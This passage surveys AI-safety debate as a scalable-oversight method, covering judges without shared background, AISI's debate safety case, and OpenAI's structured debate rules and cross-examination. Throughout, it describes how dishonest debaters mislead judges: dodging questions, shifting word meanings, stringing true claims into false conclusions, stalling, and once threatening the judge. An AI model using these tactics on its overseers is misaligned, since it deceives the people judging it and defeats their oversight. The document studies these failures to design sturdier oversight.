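Hobbhahn therefore considered a case in which the professor has an opponent. Accepted physics is fundamentally wrong, and both debaters know it. The honest debater has to teach the judge a new theory, while the dishonest one argues from the textbooks and sounds more plausible until the judge understands the replacement. If the judge stops listening before then, the dishonest debater wins. Exposing the lie doesn't help much, because to this judge the exposure sounds less credible than the lie. Shah agreed that this case rewards deception in a short debate.

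Hobbhahn changed his mind about longer debates because he thought the honest debater doesn't have to begin with the new theory. It could point out one failure of the accepted theory, then another, and gradually introduce the replacement as an explanation for them. He and Shah eventually agreed that everything depends on the original conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The history of physics gives some idea of how long this might take. In 1890, an honest debater arguing that Newton's theory of gravity was wrong could have pointed to Mercury. Astronomers knew that its orbit turned about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) a century further than the theory predicted, and the judge could have checked this in published tables. But the dishonest debater could have replied that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Mercury. Some astronomers believed this, and the same reasoning had led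 to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. A sensible judge would probably have sided with Newton. The honest debater would have needed more examples of the theory failing, and some of the best evidence didn't exist yet.

### The price of five unfamiliar premises

Some invented numbers show why the Fortnite judge is so hard to convince. Suppose the true answer depends on five premises, all new to the judge. After hearing the arguments, the judge gives each a probability of 0.8 and treats them as independent. The probability that all five are true is then

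0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

The judge thinks each premise is likely but still thinks the answer is probably wrong. An opponent who has only said "no" is ahead by 0.67 to 0.33. The traveller would have to raise the judge's probability for each premise to about 0.87 to bring the answer above one half.

If the rules make the opponent challenge one premise and accept the others, the judge has to decide only a single claim at 0.8, and the traveller wins. Narrowing the debate this way removes the penalty for needing a long explanation. Shah's reply about multiple burdens relies on this arithmetic.

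Narrowing also removes the penalty for false answers. If a false answer rests on five premises that each sound 80 per cent likely, its apparent probability also rises from 0.33 to 0.8. An honest opponent then has to pick the false premise and refute it with something the judge can check. So narrowing lets a complicated true answer be considered fairly, but the judge still has to be able to tell a good attack from a bad one.

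The example also favors the true answer by making all five premises equally believable. If the judge instead gives four of them a probability of 0.95 and the fifth 0.4, the product is still about 0.33, but the opponent attacks the fifth premise and wins because the judge thinks it is more likely false than true. In Hobbhahn's physics case, the fifth premise is that the textbooks are wrong.

If the premises tend to be true or false together, as "there are computers" and "there are computer networks" partly do, the judge could also reasonably give the whole answer any probability up to 0.8 before any narrowing. The 0.8 after narrowing assumes that the judge treats the four unchallenged premises as true. But a dishonest opponent attacks whatever this judge is most likely to doubt. That it leaves the other four unchallenged suggests they would be hard to discredit in front of this judge, but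 so would a false premise that the judge already believes.

### Holes in a true theory

Hobbhahn's change of mind rested on the idea that a refuter only needs to find a big enough flaw in the other side's case, without offering an alternative. Someone attacking a true claim can do the same. In 1906 the physicist Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict Einstein's new theory of relativity. Physicists later concluded that the measurements weren't good enough to settle the question. But a dishonest debater at the time could have just cited a real experiment by a respected scientist, while the honest debater would have had to find the fault in Kaufmann's apparatus.

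A judge who believes the old theory will also see flaws in the new one that aren't there. Relativity implies that a moving clock runs slow, which is true but sounded absurd to most people when they first heard it. The honest debater would have to choose the second of the four replies on Shah's list and argue that the implication is correct, which means convincing the judge of another thing they find incredible.

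Shah's argument therefore works best when the judge can follow an objection through to a prediction of the theory, because whether that prediction fails shows whether the flaw is real. If the debate stops before the judge can tell, the debater arguing from what the judge already believes has the advantage, and in the Fortnite debate that is the contrarian.

### Deep disagreement

Philosophers were discussing arguments between people with too little in common well before anyone proposed AI debate. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, described a couple planning the order of their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to leave the ice cream until last so it won't melt. They can argue about this because they know the same shops and both dislike melted ice cream. In a deep disagreement, the parties' underlying principles clash. Two people may agree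 on every biological fact about a fetus and still disagree about abortion. Fogelin thought argument is pointless in such cases because it appeals to a shared background that doesn't exist. He quoted Wittgenstein on people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. Wittgenstein wrote that we could give them reasons, but "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

If Fogelin is right, a debate game that reaches this point rewards persuasion, and a dishonest debater may be just as good at that.

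Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, replied that people can also resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgement. If two equally trustworthy encyclopaedias name different winners of the 1955 World Series, readers of both should suspend judgement until they learn more. Feldman saw no reason to treat disputes over basic principles differently. A debate judge can suspend judgement if the rules ask for probabilities, but not if they require a winner. Under Kosoy's scoring rule, an even split gives both debaters zero. Zero is still a good result for a debater who would have lost on the merits, and that debater may have done nothing except cast doubt.

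Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, notes that Feldman was answering only one reading of Fogelin, on which basic principles are by nature closed to argument. On the other reading, the problem is a lack of common ground, which is closer to the judge's position in 1800. Phillips (2008) addressed that reading in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*. She argued that people need to share a language and some procedures, such as defending a claim when challenged, but don't need to share beliefs about the topic. An expert in ancient life, for example, can give a layperson the necessary facts during the argument. She conceded that this gets much harder when beliefs are far apart and time is short. Two doctors with opposed views on medical ethics and a few minutes to decide will probably stop giving reasons. Debate games have turn limits, so this concession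 may matter more to them than her claim that argument doesn't require shared beliefs about the topic.

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, thought that people usually reach common ground by arguing, as they expose hidden weaknesses in each other's views and gradually shift their own. This is close to what Shah and Hobbhahn hoped the honest debater could do with physics, but Lugg was thinking of public controversies that run for years.

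### Rules about starting points

In the pragma-dialectical theory of argumentation, developed at the University of Amsterdam, the parties to a discussion establish which premises they both accept before they argue. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) lists ten rules of reasonable discussion. One of them, the Starting Point Rule, forbids falsely claiming that the parties have accepted a premise or falsely denying that they have. Under this rule, a debater who accepted ordinary arithmetic at the outset couldn't start disputing it when a calculation went against them.

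The theory also distinguishes doubt from denial. According to *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2001), someone who only doubts a claim has nothing to prove, but someone who asserts the opposite has to defend it, and presenting a denial as a doubt is a fallacy. Under this rule, the defender of Newton would have to account for Mercury. The rule would constrain the opponent in 1800 much less, because the judge already accepts that "nobody has played such a game".

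Neither rule creates common ground where there is none. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call it a waste of time to begin a critical discussion without a shared starting point. In Hobbhahn's physics case, the Starting Point Rule could even help the dishonest debater. If everyone began by accepting the textbooks, that debater could accuse the honest one of going back on an agreed premise. Under the theory, a party can withdraw a presumption by producing evidence against it, but the honest debater would then have to find flaws in accepted physics that this judge will recognise.

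### The assumption of good human input

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) outline how a developer might argue that an AI agent, trained through debate and doing research inside an AI company, won't sabotage it. Among other things, the argument explicitly requires "good human input", meaning that human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that judges face.

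The sketch treats debate as a shortcut for an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of each line of argument. If the judges are systematically wrong, the full process may be wrong too, and a perfect debate will reproduce the mistake. Random errors matter less because they should even out over training.

Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring the systematic errors with trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere. Where nobody knows the answers, researchers can look only for biases they already know about. It is also unclear how small the errors need to be. The team expected this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument, but hoped that better tools, judge selection and debate rules would help. They limited the sketch to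 questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expected people to be less biased.

Even there, they worried about truths that are hard to argue for step by step. An experienced researcher may know that a project won't work because it resembles many others that failed. The researcher is right but can't list the premises behind this judgment, so an opponent who demands them will look more rigorous.

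*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the institute, is more pessimistic about human judgement in this field. It argues that many tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria for success and that people's judgement on them is systematically flawed. The forum version adds that debate may not work on such tasks because it has no good way of combining correlated pieces of evidence. The calculation with five premises assumed that this problem did not arise. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn, in *Confirmation Bias*, that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors.

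### Letting the attacker overrule the judge

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human verdicts on up to a fraction ε of all questions with any verdicts he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds whichever verdicts he replaces, so a lie that depends on a few human mistakes will fail.

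A true answer may also depend on only a few of the judge's verdicts. Suppose ε, the share of verdicts Bob can rewrite, is one per cent, and there are a million possible questions. Bob can then rewrite 10,000 verdicts, so if every argument for Alice's answer relies on the same 200, he can reverse them all. A commenter gave the example of a judge who knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, only a tiny fraction of the judge's verdicts are relevant. If Bob can choose which verdicts to rewrite after seeing the question, he can reverse all the relevant ones, and Alice loses unless she can prove her answer without the judge. The rule therefore lets a debater who is attacking a true answer contradict the judge as well as the opponent.

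The estimate of ε also depends on which questions are used to measure it. People may be right about nearly all the questions they ordinarily meet, but usually wrong about the strange ones that trained debaters steer them towards. The proposal's defenders suggested estimating ε by giving expert teams more time on a sample of questions. Failing that, they would raise ε until it started to block useful work, then lower it a little. They admitted that the second method sets ε by what is competitive rather than by what is safe.

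### Theories the overseers can't reach

In an online discussion of the safety case, Wei Dai, who has long written about philosophy and AI risk, doubted that human judgement on philosophical questions is reliable enough to depend on so heavily. He argued that people accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, and that formal theories that looked good at first have turned out to be flawed. He asked what would happen if developers built an AI system through debate but replaced human judgement with Newtonian physics whenever a question involved physics. He thought the result would be "pretty disastrous", especially if the system had adversaries.

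One of the institute's researchers extended the analogy by supposing that the overseers know theory A, which is wrong in extreme conditions. The AI systems have discovered a better theory B, but no debate can explain it to the overseers. The overseers still know roughly the range of conditions, such as energies and distances, in which people have tested theory A. An honest debater can then argue that the question depends on using theory A outside that range, and that the judge shouldn't answer it. This is much easier than teaching theory B. The limits of Newton's physics, for example, became visible long before anyone had a replacement.

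It would also give the honest debater in Hobbhahn's physics case an alternative to losing. A contrarian could misuse the same move by claiming that an ordinary question lies outside the tested range. But a judge can look up the record of past experiments, so this claim is easier to check than a flat denial. Dai would presumably reply that philosophy has no such record. He had already complained that people can see that their formal theories fail on some questions but can't say where those theories are reliable.

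The researcher accepted that the approach limits what the AI systems can do for people, because the overseers can't use theory B, even though the systems can. He thought the limit was tolerable unless success requires perfect answers, as it might if several AI systems were competing and theory B gave one of them a decisive advantage.

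## Can a structured format stop a debater from dodging?

Three years before Hobbhahn's essay, a team at OpenAI ran debates for judges who lacked some of the concepts they needed, though the gap was much smaller than in the Fortnite example. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics but whose wrong answers can sound convincing. The debaters understood the problems much better than the judges did. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. Does the water level fall, stay the same or rise when the cube melts? It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water and, since the air weighs almost nothing, the cube melts into that same weight of water.

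In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe their work from the second half of 2019 on how people who aren't experts can get correct answers from people who are. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and incorrect answers. In their debates, people stood in for the AI systems. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

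The team had first planned to have crowd workers judge the debates and to compare their accuracy statistically with that of judges who had seen nothing, or only a single explanation that might be wrong. But crowd workers tended to rush. The team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The team decided that a good format should give the honest debater an obvious advantage, and a 90 per cent target was also quicker to check.

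Finding suitable questions also took some work. The team had trouble with one about slinkies because videos show what the toy does, but none of the debaters could explain why. Other questions were underspecified, which became clear only when someone tried to argue for the "wrong" answer and found it reasonable.

### What went wrong in free text

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, and dishonest debaters often avoided the honest debater's questions. During a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "the density varying" meant, and added a question of their own. This gained them time and gave the honest debater something to answer.

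Judges struggled to remember which objections a debater had dealt with. Debaters often repeated slightly different versions of their most persuasive point instead of narrowing the dispute. Pretending to cooperate in this way is harder for a judge to punish than an outright refusal, such as Alice's refusal to explain her 92 in Demski's addition debate.

More careful reading might not have solved this. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes imagined listening to two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand, with each saying the other has made a mistake. Even if you follow every sentence, you don't know which accusation to pursue.

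Dishonest debaters could also win by choosing a misleading way to break down the problem and then making claims that were each true. With the ice cube, for instance, a debater could say that part of the bubble is below the waterline and that the air escapes when the ice melts. Both claims can be true, and together they suggest that the water level will fall. An honest debater who attacks this argument ends up talking about the bubble, even though the correct explanation is about weight.

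Barnes and colleagues thought honest debaters did worse when reduced to attacking than when they made a constructive case themselves. This counts somewhat against the idea that the objecting side has the advantage. In these debates, the debater who set the framework seemed to have the advantage, and the dishonest debater benefited from setting it first.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, worried more generally that attack and defence might not be evenly matched, and that constructive and destructive argument might not be either. He drew on policy debate, a competitive American format in which two teams argue for and against a resolution. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), by a former policy debater, describes how that format handles part of the problem. Each speaker gives a constructive speech and later a rebuttal, which may not contain new arguments.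 The side defending the resolution speaks first and last. The paper recommends similar rules for AI debate because AI critics in recent training experiments saved their best criticism for the final turn.

Other former competitors who now work on AI debate replied that human formats are more useful as warnings. One said that the formats under the most competitive pressure have few rules left beyond two named sides, speaking times and a resolution announced in advance, and that debaters often ignore the resolution.

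### The structured rules

OpenAI's new format gave both debaters the same jobs. Each had to build an argument, and each got to attack the other's. A round worked like this:

1. One debater defends a claim, and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both write a supporting argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims and, together with the claim or objection it supports, may take up at most 250 characters.
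3. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again in no more than 250 characters. They can object to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together.
4. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
5. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the debaters drop everything else.
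6. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

The judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it. The judge can read earlier rounds, but only to understand the last one. The team hadn't decided how to pick the objection in step 5, so for the time being it let the dishonest debater choose, because that was a harder test of the format.

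Judges were to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Anything both debaters accepted therefore counted as true, and a debater lost if there was clear evidence that they had lied. These rules give the judge some premises even on an unfamiliar subject, and more whenever the debaters agree.

The assumption fails if both debaters are lying. The team argued that this wouldn't change the best strategy, as long as honesty still beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time. But having two liars might make honesty harder to learn. A system that lies a lot needs some reward for lying slightly less, and it won't get one from a judge who reliably prefers only complete honesty.

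### Counting the primes up to 20

The writeup illustrates the rules with a dispute about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are 8. Suppose the dishonest debater defends the total of 9 by claiming that there are 5 primes up to 10 and 4 between 10 and 20. The second count is correct (11, 13, 17 and 19), so the honest debater objects only to the first, saying that there are 4 primes up to 10.

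In free text, the dishonest debater could change the subject, but in the structured format they have to concede or challenge. If they concede, their own argument gives 4 + 4 = 8, the honest debater's answer. So they challenge, and the next round is about the numbers up to 10.

This time the dishonest debater says there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 between 5 and 10, for a total of 5, which counts the number 5 twice. The honest debater asks what "between" means, using cross-examination, which the team added to deal with ambiguity. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then objects that only one prime lies in that range, and the dispute moves to that count.

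The judge now has to look at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Only 7 is prime, so the dishonest debater loses the round and the whole debate.

### Which answer is better

*Debate update* describes further ways the team had found by December 2020 for a dishonest debater to escape, and how it responded. One problem was that debaters had been arguing over whether claims were true, which isn't always clear. A standard example is "The king of France is bald", since France has no king. A true answer can also be unhelpful. Filan, an Australian citizen living in the United States, gave the example of someone who asks "Is Daniel an Australian?" to find out whether he lives in America, and would be misled by a truthful yes.

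The team therefore had debaters argue over which of two answers to a question was better. Each debater proposed sub-questions with answers, and the opponent could suggest other answers. The format also helped an honest debater who was uncertain, because "probably this, but possibly that" can be a better answer than a confident claim.

But "better" gives debaters something new to argue about. Barnes told Filan that some policy debate teams argue that voting for them would have good consequences, such as making policy debate more fun and so benefiting students, rather than trying to show that their position is correct. An AI debater could do the same. In theory, the judge could refuse to consider such arguments, but Barnes didn't want to rule them out entirely because people will sometimes ask AI systems what to do. Barnes and Hubinger also discussed a sillier version, in which a debater tells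 the judge that the judge will suffer horribly unless they choose its answer.

Debaters could also mislead the judge using only true claims. Letting the honest debater pursue a single claim doesn't help when every claim is true. The team therefore added another question to every round, about which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. In the bubble argument, the honest debater can accept both claims and pursue this question instead, explaining that a bubble makes the cube float higher without adding weight, so the two claims don't imply that the water level will fall.

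### Paying to continue

Who chooses the next topic also matters. The team considered letting both debaters propose one and picking a proposal at random. But then a dishonest debater can ask the same question whenever their proposal is picked, and the debate may never reach anything the judge understands. Barnes was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a method that keeps producing draws is useless.

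The judge can't choose well either, for the same reason they can't choose between the two physicists. The debaters often do know which accusation will hold up, so after each round the team has both say whether they will give up a small part of their score to decide where the debate continues. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends.

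Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a debater loses 0.02 points for each choice they make. An honest debater who needs ten choices to reach a flaw finishes with 0.8. A dishonest debater who makes ten irrelevant choices and gets a draw finishes with −0.2. This is still better than losing, so someone assigned the wrong answer may well stall. But a debater who could choose their own answer would do better with the honest one, which would score 0 against an honest opponent if identical answers count as a draw and neither side loses points by continuing.

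The payment has to be small enough that the honest debater can still carry out the search. It also helps only a debater who knows where to look, and the team later found that dishonest debaters could build arguments whose flaw neither side could locate.

### Scoring probabilities

Debaters sometimes have to give probabilities, which creates another way to win dishonestly. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent, and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time.

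A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because a debater gets the best expected score by reporting their actual belief. The team's rule measures how much the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. Using natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains

ln(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ 0.02

when the claim is true, and

ln(0.0001 / 0.02) ≈ −5.30

when it is false. The average is 0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.30, or about −0.09. The exaggeration usually wins by a little but occasionally loses by a lot, so it doesn't pay overall. For this to work, training has to reward the debaters' scores and not just how often they win.

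Probabilities also cause trouble when claims depend on each other. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true, which would make the honest answer wrong. The honest debater is sure that one of them is false but doesn't know which. If the honest debater gives each a 50 per cent chance of being true and the judge treats them as independent, the judge will conclude that there is a 25 per cent chance that both are true. The team solved this by having debaters answer each question as if the earlier answers were correct. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50 per cent chance of being true and that, if A is true, B is false.

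### What happens to a bare contradiction

Alice would find it much harder to win the addition debate under these rules. She would have to support her 92 with at least two claims, written before she saw Bob's. If she objected to his 50 and he challenged her, the next round would be about her objection, and she would have to support that too.

With recursion payments, the judge also doesn't trust a disputed claim by default. An unsupported answer loses to one whose support eventually reaches something the judge can check, and draws with another unsupported answer. An answer that rests on a circular or endless argument, which had been one of Demski's main worries, is treated as unsupported too. The honest debater gives a different answer and refuses to spend points on more rounds. If the dishonest debater continues, they spend points on an argument that never reaches a conclusion.

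The 2019 rules still leave some room for empty objections. Debaters can't challenge an objection made in the last permitted round, so nobody has to defend it. A judge who can't check the disputed claim must again decide whom to trust. One former competitor who replied to the policy debate proposal suggested recursion payments, which would let a debater facing a bad last-minute argument get another round to answer it.

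Barnes and colleagues also weren't sure what a judge should conclude from a concession. They had told judges to treat a conceded objection as more likely than not to be valid, but they were fairly sure this was wrong. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10 per cent chance of winning and raises a false objection that would win 15 per cent of the time if challenged. Challenging it would leave the honest debater with an 85 per cent chance of winning. If conceding it would leave them with 87 per cent, they do better to concede. The judge then treats the false objection as probably valid, and the dishonest debater's chance rises from 10 to 13 per cent, so a losing debater has good reason to keep objecting.

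### How much testing the rules received

The team ran debates, looked for tricks that beat the honest debater, changed the rules and tried again. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this. Neither the writeup nor the later update reports how often judges were right, or compares the structured rules with free text on the same questions. The claim that structure helped therefore rests on the team's own judgement. It deserves some weight, because they were trying to break their own rules and published the problems they found.

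In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for volunteers who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception". They would try to beat trained honest debaters, whom the team was recruiting at $30 an hour. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. Barnes expected this pilot to expose faults in the experimental setup, and planned to recruit more people or offer prizes if the format itself held up.

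The team also had to change how it chose judges. It now accepted only crowd workers who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that judges could follow an argument but still needed the debate. Debaters who disagreed about what a problem meant could ask someone who knew the problem's wording but not its answer and didn't see the debate.

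Many later experiments used different tasks. Repeatable tests of whether a non-expert can supervise an expert are hard to build, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes reading comprehension with long texts as a common substitute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most findings on debate come from settings where the judge can't see the reference material. Debaters in these settings can often settle a dispute by quoting it. OpenAI's team had tried a task of this kind but preferred physics, partly because the judge would have to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

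Recent tests with AI models give mixed evidence on whether additional rounds help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) tested debates on code, logic and mathematics in which a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution. Judges did just as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening speech as when they also saw rebuttals. In the pairings of debaters and judges where debate failed, the judges summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Narrowing a dispute to a simple sum can't help much if the judge makes mistakes like these. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, according to an earlier version of the paper.

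*Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) found some benefit from rebuttals, but on only ten coding questions. Without a critic, selecting the solutions that did best with the judge from up to twenty samples made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed the effect, and a rebuttal round raised accuracy further. Neither test provides much evidence about OpenAI's rules, because a rebuttal lets debaters answer each other without forcing them to settle one narrow claim.

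*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) drops the rule that an opponent picks which sub-claim to challenge. Its newer recursive format is designed for arguments whose flaws are hard to find. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied this format empirically and found a gap between the theory's guarantees and the agents' learned behavior.

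## How does cross-examination hold an opponent to fixed premises?

A debater who has to defend one specific claim can still avoid refutation by changing what the claim means. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem after their rules narrowed debates to small disputes. Debaters had little room to define an unfamiliar concept in a few hundred characters, and a claim taken out of a longer argument lost the context that made it clear. The team responded by letting debaters cross-examine a copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has since developed.

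### A claim with two meanings

A dishonest debater can argue for Y by asserting X and claiming that X implies Y, when X has two reasonable readings. X is true on one reading but implies Y only on the other, which is false. The debater can then claim to have meant the true reading when the opponent challenges X, and the false one when the opponent challenges the step from X to Y. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under pressure.

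One physics debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

The mistake is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and the bubble, which is entirely below the waterline, takes up 200 cubic centimetres. The iceberg displaces its own weight in water, which is 900 cubic centimetres, with 700 displaced by ice and 200 by air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 900 cubic centimetres of ice are under water. The displacement of the ice alone rises from 700 to 900, but the water level doesn't change because the ice and air together were already displacing 900.

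"Its displacement increases" is therefore true of the ice alone, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases. The debater could talk about the ice when the opponent disputed the increase, and about the whole iceberg when the opponent disputed the spill.

An honest debater can try to explain to the judge that the opponent has switched a word's meaning, but the judge then has to keep in mind both what the opponent needed the word to mean in an earlier round and what they are defending now. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably, even with volume, which is easier to grasp than most of physics. The honest debater can also ask which meaning the opponent intended, which is enough if there are only two meanings. But if pinning down a concept takes more text than the judge can read, every answer leaves at least two readings open. The judge can't rule against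 anyone who is vague either, because honest debaters have the same character limit and are vague too.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) deals with loose wording by assigning each AI debater one of two specific statements, one true and one false. This stops debaters from drifting towards the same position in different words, but it doesn't fix the meaning of the words they use in their arguments.

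### Questioning a saved copy

Under OpenAI's rules, a debater could cross-examine the opponent instead of making an argument. The debater picked one of the opponent's earlier claims, objections or answers and wrote a question of up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent wrote that text, would answer within the same limit. The debater could do this roughly ten times and choose which exchange to show the judge. The questioning happened outside the main debate, so it took none of the judge's time until somebody quoted it.

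It is easy to question an earlier version of a debater when the debater is a language model. Its only record of the debate is the text in front of it, so deleting the later messages restores the earlier version. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes erasing the opponent's memory of the debate so far, asking it to commit to whether a statement is true or false, and carrying the answer back into the debate.

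In human policy debate, speakers face three minutes of questions after each constructive speech, and *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends similar questioning for AI to uncover errors and bad citations. But a policy debater knows how the round is going and can guess how an answer will be used. The saved copy in the iceberg debate can't tell whether its answer will be used against the increase in displacement or against the spill, so it can't choose whichever meaning helps its case.

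The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. Barnes and colleagues considered three possible results:

- **The copies usually say "only the ice".** The honest debater quotes this and attacks the step to the spill. More ice under water doesn't mean that more water has been pushed aside.
- **The copies usually say "the ice and the air".** The honest debater quotes this and attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. The air doesn't sink, it escapes, and the total displacement stays the same.
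- **The copies refuse to answer, or say that neither option is right.** The honest debater rephrases the question to meet any genuine complaint. If that fails, they show the judge the refusal. The team only hoped that this would be enough.

A copy may also give different answers on different tries. The honest debater can then quote two that contradict each other, which gives the judge good reason to rule against the opponent. Ten tries are usually enough, because if a copy chooses between two answers at random, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512. If it nearly always gives the same answer, the honest debater can treat that answer as a commitment.

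### Building premises during the debate

Cross-examination is useful even when no word is ambiguous. Before the main argument, debaters can put statements to each other's copies to find out what both accept. Since the judge treats whatever both accept as true, these answers give the debate shared premises that nobody had to agree on in advance. If a debater later disputes one of these premises, the opponent can quote the earlier answer.

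Cross-examination also helps Bob when Alice won't show her work. Suppose she says only that the eight numbers that add up to 91 total 92. Bob asks one copy of her for the total of the first four numbers and another copy for the total of the last four. If the two answers don't add up to 92, he shows the judge both. If they do, at least one is false, and he attacks it. If Alice had said only that his 91 was wrong, he could have asked which of his two half-totals she disputed. In either case, she has to give an answer that can be checked or let the judge see her refuse.

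A debater who refuses to say whether a claim is true also shouldn't be able to rely on it later, because the opponent can show the judge the earlier refusal.

AI agents can also keep their commitments in writing. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents a system in which each agent maintains a numbered list of definitions, assumptions, pieces of evidence and claims, and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. Other agents can attack any item by its number, for instance by arguing that a definition is too broad. No item may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. If an attack lowers a definition's strength from 0.9 to 0.3, every item that depends on it is capped at 0.3.

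The strength of the agent's overall position is

(average strength of its n claims) × n / (n + 1).

An agent with a single claim can't score above 0.5, however sure it is, while four claims at 0.8 confidence score 0.64. This penalizes bare contradiction but also rewards padding, since nine claims at 0.7 score 0.63. Giovannelli and Kent built the system for questions without settled answers, so their experiments measure how positions move, not whether they become more accurate. The values they gave the judging model largely decided which way a debate went, so writing premises down didn't make the judge's own premises matter less.

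One of the former competitors who replied to the policy debate proposal also pointed out that if debaters must state their whole case in advance, debate can handle only problems in a class called MA, roughly those whose answers have a short proof that a judge can check with the help of some random choices. Cross-examination commits debaters in a similar way without making them write out an argument too long for anyone to read.

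### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends what a debate can settle. Without it, debate reaches the problems in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano showed that with it, debate reaches NEXP, the class of problems for which a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For a question 100 symbols long, such a proof might run to 2¹⁰⁰ symbols. NEXP contains PSPACE, and researchers generally believe it is much larger.

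The clearest example is a computer that runs for 2ⁿ steps and has more in its memory at each step than the judge could read. The dishonest debater lies about what the memory contains at the end. As with the sum, the honest debater wants to keep halving the dispute until a single bad step is left. To do so, they need to know what the opponent claims the memory contained halfway through.

If the memory were small, the opponent would have to write out its contents. Because it is huge, the opponent can give only a short description, which fits an enormous number of possible contents. After a round or two, many of these follow from the start of the disputed stretch, and many others lead to its claimed end. None does both, but the honest debater can't show which half of the stretch is wrong, because the opponent can decide later which contents they meant.

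Copies of the opponent saved at the start of the debate let the honest debater catch it changing its answers to suit the dispute. The honest debater can ask a copy for the 57th bit of memory at step 1,000, for example. The copy isn't told which part of the run is in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer. If the copies have a usual answer for every bit at every step, those answers form a full record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. The record ends in a false result, so it must contain a bad step, and the honest debater steers the debate to that step. It involves only a few bits, so the judge can check it. If the opponent states the bits as the copies would, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the opponent changes one, the honest debater quotes a copy that gave a different answer.

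Complexity theorists have shown that a weak verifier can check proofs for problems in NEXP by questioning two powerful provers who can't communicate. Police rely on the same principle when they question suspects in separate rooms.

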